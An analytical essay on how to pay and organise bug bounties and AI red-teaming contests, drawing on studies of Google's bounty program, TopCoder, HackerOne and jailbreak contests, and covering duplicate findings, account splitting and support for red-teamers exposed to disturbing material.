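In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty program from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months from July, using 957 distinct bugs from 487 people. The monthly number of bugs rose by about 13, or 37%, but statistical tests found no clear jump when the rewards changed. The evidence is stronger for valuable bugs. The number in the most sensitive products rose by three a month, and two Google programs that kept their old rewards saw no significant change.

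We can also use the published averages to estimate the cost of each additional bug, assuming the higher rewards caused the whole increase. Google's reviewers label reports of exceptional quality "high merit". Some bugs belong to both groups in the table.

| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Extra spending per extra bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| High merit | 1.5 and 4.7 | $5,064 and $13,017 | $16,800 |
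| High or critical severity | 9.9 and 15.3 | $2,292 and $7,558 | $17,100 |

Each extra severe bug cost more than twice the new average reward, because Google also paid the higher rate for bugs it would have received anyway. An AI developer that doubles its bounty should expect the same problem. The extra cost may still be small compared with the damage a serious weakness could do.

The elasticity of bug discovery with respect to reward is the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in reward. Wang and colleagues estimate it at 1.34 for high-merit bugs (95% interval 0.36 to 5.39) and 0.24 for severe ones (0.08 to 0.58). Agyemang reports a median elasticity of only 0.1 to 0.2 for the number of valid reports that bounty programs receive. Higher pay may therefore improve what people look for more than it increases the number of reports. That would suit a developer that wants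 a few serious jailbreaks and already generates ordinary ones automatically.

Google's higher rewards didn't bring in noticeably more newcomers each month, but a small group of them was unusually productive. Returning participants also found more of the high-value bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that higher rewards attract professionals, while people who come across a bug by chance need only enough to make reporting it worthwhile.

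The data end in December 2024. Wang and colleagues report that in 2025 people began sending bounty programs large numbers of poor AI-written reports, sometimes more than reviewers could handle. A developer that raises its bounty today should also budget for checking more reports.

### More entrants and repeat hunters

More entrants give a contest more chances of an exceptional result but lower each entrant's chance of winning. Boudreau and colleagues measured both effects on TopCoder, a site where programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems. The site divided entrants into groups of up to 20, and group sizes varied for mostly accidental reasons, such as people failing to show up. The study covers 645 problems and 9,661 contests, counting each group's work on one problem as a contest.

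Each extra rival lowered the group's average score by about 4.6 points, from a typical score of 283. It also lowered the best score by about 5.5 points when a problem drew on one field of knowledge, but raised it by about 2.2 when the problem drew on several. Boudreau and colleagues argue that extra attempts are more useful on the mixed problems because nobody knows in advance which approach will work. By this reasoning, a developer should open a contest to many people when it has no idea how its model might fail, and invite a few when the job is to adapt a known attack. However, almost all the groups had between 15 and 20 members, so the study can't show what happens when 500 people enter.

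Cash seems to have mattered little on TopCoder. Only about a third of the contests offered it, and the company's executives saw little difference in performance between those contests and the rest. Extra rivals also lowered scores by a similar amount with or without cash. In the contests without cash, contestants still competed for a public rating that employers used.

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 people randomly assigned to 755 contests. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A theoretical reason, given in *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, is that a larger field raises the best result a strong contestant can expect to face, so winning takes more effort. If a developer cares only about the best attack, the fall in average effort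 may not matter much.

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) studied 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew with the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many bugs found. Doubling the hunters in one program may not have the same effect, because programs that cover more software probably have both more bugs to find and more people looking.

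The results for individual hunters are more useful for setting pay. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the chance that a hunter reaches a *k*th bug in one program by the total reward for *k* bugs:

$$U_k \propto k^{-1.85}\times k^{1.40} = k^{-0.45}.$$

By this measure, the expected payoff at the tenth bug is about 35% of the payoff at the first. To keep the expected payoff constant, the program would have to pay about 2.8 times as much in total for ten bugs, assuming the extra money didn't change how many people reached the tenth. When Maillart and colleagues added up each hunter's results across all programs, the expected payoff rose slightly with *k*, so hunters do better by moving between programs. Hunters do move when new programs launch. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing program.

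Maillart and colleagues therefore advise programs to recruit new people rather than work harder to keep those who have already done well. But veterans of Google's program found more high-value bugs after rewards rose, which is a reason not to neglect experienced people. A developer could attract new people and keep veterans by raising its bounties for a few weeks after releasing a new model, similar to the temporary increases Maillart and colleagues suggest for major software updates.

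### When the measure sets the pay

Once a measure determines pay, people have a reason to raise their score in ways that don't help the developer. Paying per success, for example, rewards people for repeating the same attack. Gray Swan's 2025 rules credited each person only once for a given behavior on a given model, but the same trick could still earn money on many models and behaviors. At $5 per success, the 63 near-copies that one person wrote in the later contest would have earned up to $315 for a single technique.

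The remedy is to pay for each distinct weakness, perhaps with a small bonus for showing how widely an attack works. Someone then has to group the attacks by weakness, and contestants will dispute the groupings. Dziemian and colleagues left repeated strategies in their data because they weren't sure how to remove them. At $60 an hour and ten minutes for each of the 8,648 successful attacks, human review would cost about $86,000, more than twice the prize pool. A program could sort the attacks first so that people check only the cases that affect a payment, but it would miss some repeats.

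Paying only the first finder discourages sharing. Gray Swan's first-break bonus went to one person per model and round, and the rules banned sharing successful attacks until 30 days after the contest. Two people who had each solved half of a round couldn't combine their work. A developer could publish techniques every week and pay each technique's inventor a royalty, say 20% of any bounty that someone else earns by building on it. Red-teamers would argue about whose technique an attack built on. Their searches would also no longer be independent, so the overlap between their findings would be less useful for estimating how many weaknesses remain.

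If the developer wants to keep that information, it can let people keep working separately and pay a second, independent finder half the usual bounty. If a third of the findings have a second finder, this adds about 17% to total bounty payments.

Red-teamers can increase their Shapley shares by copying findings or using extra accounts. If each weakness is worth $1,000 and its finders split the money equally, someone who copies a finding from its only finder gets $500 and adds nothing. Someone with *m* accounts who shares a weakness with *k* other finders gets *m*/(*m* + *k*) of the money. When ten people find the same weakness, each should get $100. If one of them reports it from ten accounts, that person gets $526 and the other nine get $53 each.

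Identity checks prevent most account splitting, but they take staff time and drive away people who want to stay anonymous. To deter copying, the developer can keep reports sealed until a deadline and look at the failed attempts that led to each finding, since someone who copied an attack will usually have few. Sealing reports keeps red-teamers from learning from each other until the deadline, and someone has to read the records of failed attempts.

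The developer can also cheat, by reading people's reports, rerunning its automated attacker until it finds the same weaknesses, and then counting the attacker as another finder. That would halve the payment for any weakness that only one person had found. To prevent this, the developer should commit to a list of the automated attacker's findings before opening any reports. The developer will then sometimes pay the full amount for a weakness that the attacker would have found a day later.

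Many contests also ban automation, partly because a program could flood a leaderboard. Huntr's $15,000 contest in 2026 required contestants to type every attack by hand. A ban makes a contest fairer, but the results don't show what people can do with good tools, which a developer needs to know when hiring red-teamers.

### Paying for a search that finds nothing

Bounties become less attractive as models become more robust. For a red-teamer who would spend $1,800 worth of time, a $50,000 bounty breaks even only if the chance of winning is at least 3.6%. If better safeguards cut that chance to 1%, the bounty would have to rise to $180,000 to break even. Many people will stop looking before the chance falls that low, and the developer may mistake their absence for evidence that the model is safe.

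A search that finds nothing can be worth paying for, even though it leads to no repair. In the earlier example, a developer sees a 50% chance of a serious weakness, which an expert would find 80% of the time. Suppose releasing the model with the weakness would cost $1 million on average, while delaying the release to add a safeguard would cost $200,000 and remove the risk. Without a search, the developer should delay, because releasing has an expected cost of $500,000.

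If the expert finds the weakness, the developer still delays, so the search saves nothing. If the expert finds nothing, which happens 60% of the time, the chance of a weakness falls to about 17%. Releasing then has an expected cost of about $167,000, or $33,000 less than delaying. The search therefore saves about $20,000 on average, all of it when the expert finds nothing. A bounty would pay the expert only for finding the weakness.

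Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses a proposal for bounty programs to give talented people grants that they keep even if they find no bugs. Trail of Bits replies that combining such grants with invitation-only programs and rising rewards isn't much different from hiring a consulting firm, and asks how newcomers could build the reputation they need for an invitation. Trail of Bits is itself a security consultancy, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the comparison seems fair. For a developer that wants a careful search, an ordinary contract may be simplest.

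A careless search also finds nothing, which is a problem for either arrangement. The developer can require a record of what the person tried and plant some known weaknesses in a test copy of the system. Suppose a careful searcher finds each planted weakness 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. With five planted, requiring at least three would pass about 94% of careful searchers and 6% of careless ones. Planted weaknesses take time to build, and searching for them leaves less time to find real ones. They may also be easier to find than the ones the developer has missed, so passing is better evidence of diligence than of the ability to find something new.

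### Pay and conditions for disturbing work

Pay tied to results is a particularly bad fit for work with disturbing material. The most successful red-teamers see the worst responses, and anyone who stops because they are upset loses the chance to earn.

The most direct evidence on the strain of red-teaming is Kim and colleagues' study of stereotyping, in which five of 20 participants needed follow-up support after a single session. The study doesn't show how months of such work would affect people. Nobody seems to have tested whether the way red-teamers are paid changes the harm.

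For now, hourly pay with a right to stop or switch topics is the safer choice. Breaks, training and support should count as paid time. If a person on $60 an hour spends five hours of an eight-hour day attacking the model, each of those five hours costs the developer $96. Follow-up counseling adds less. If a quarter of the team needs three sessions at $150 each, the average is about $113 per person.

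Extra pay for the most disturbing topics gives people who need the money a reason to hide their distress. Paying everyone the same higher rate, whatever they work on, avoids this, though it means paying more for the easier topics. Developers should also keep the most disturbing topics out of open contests, where they can't screen entrants and nobody is likely to notice if one needs to stop.
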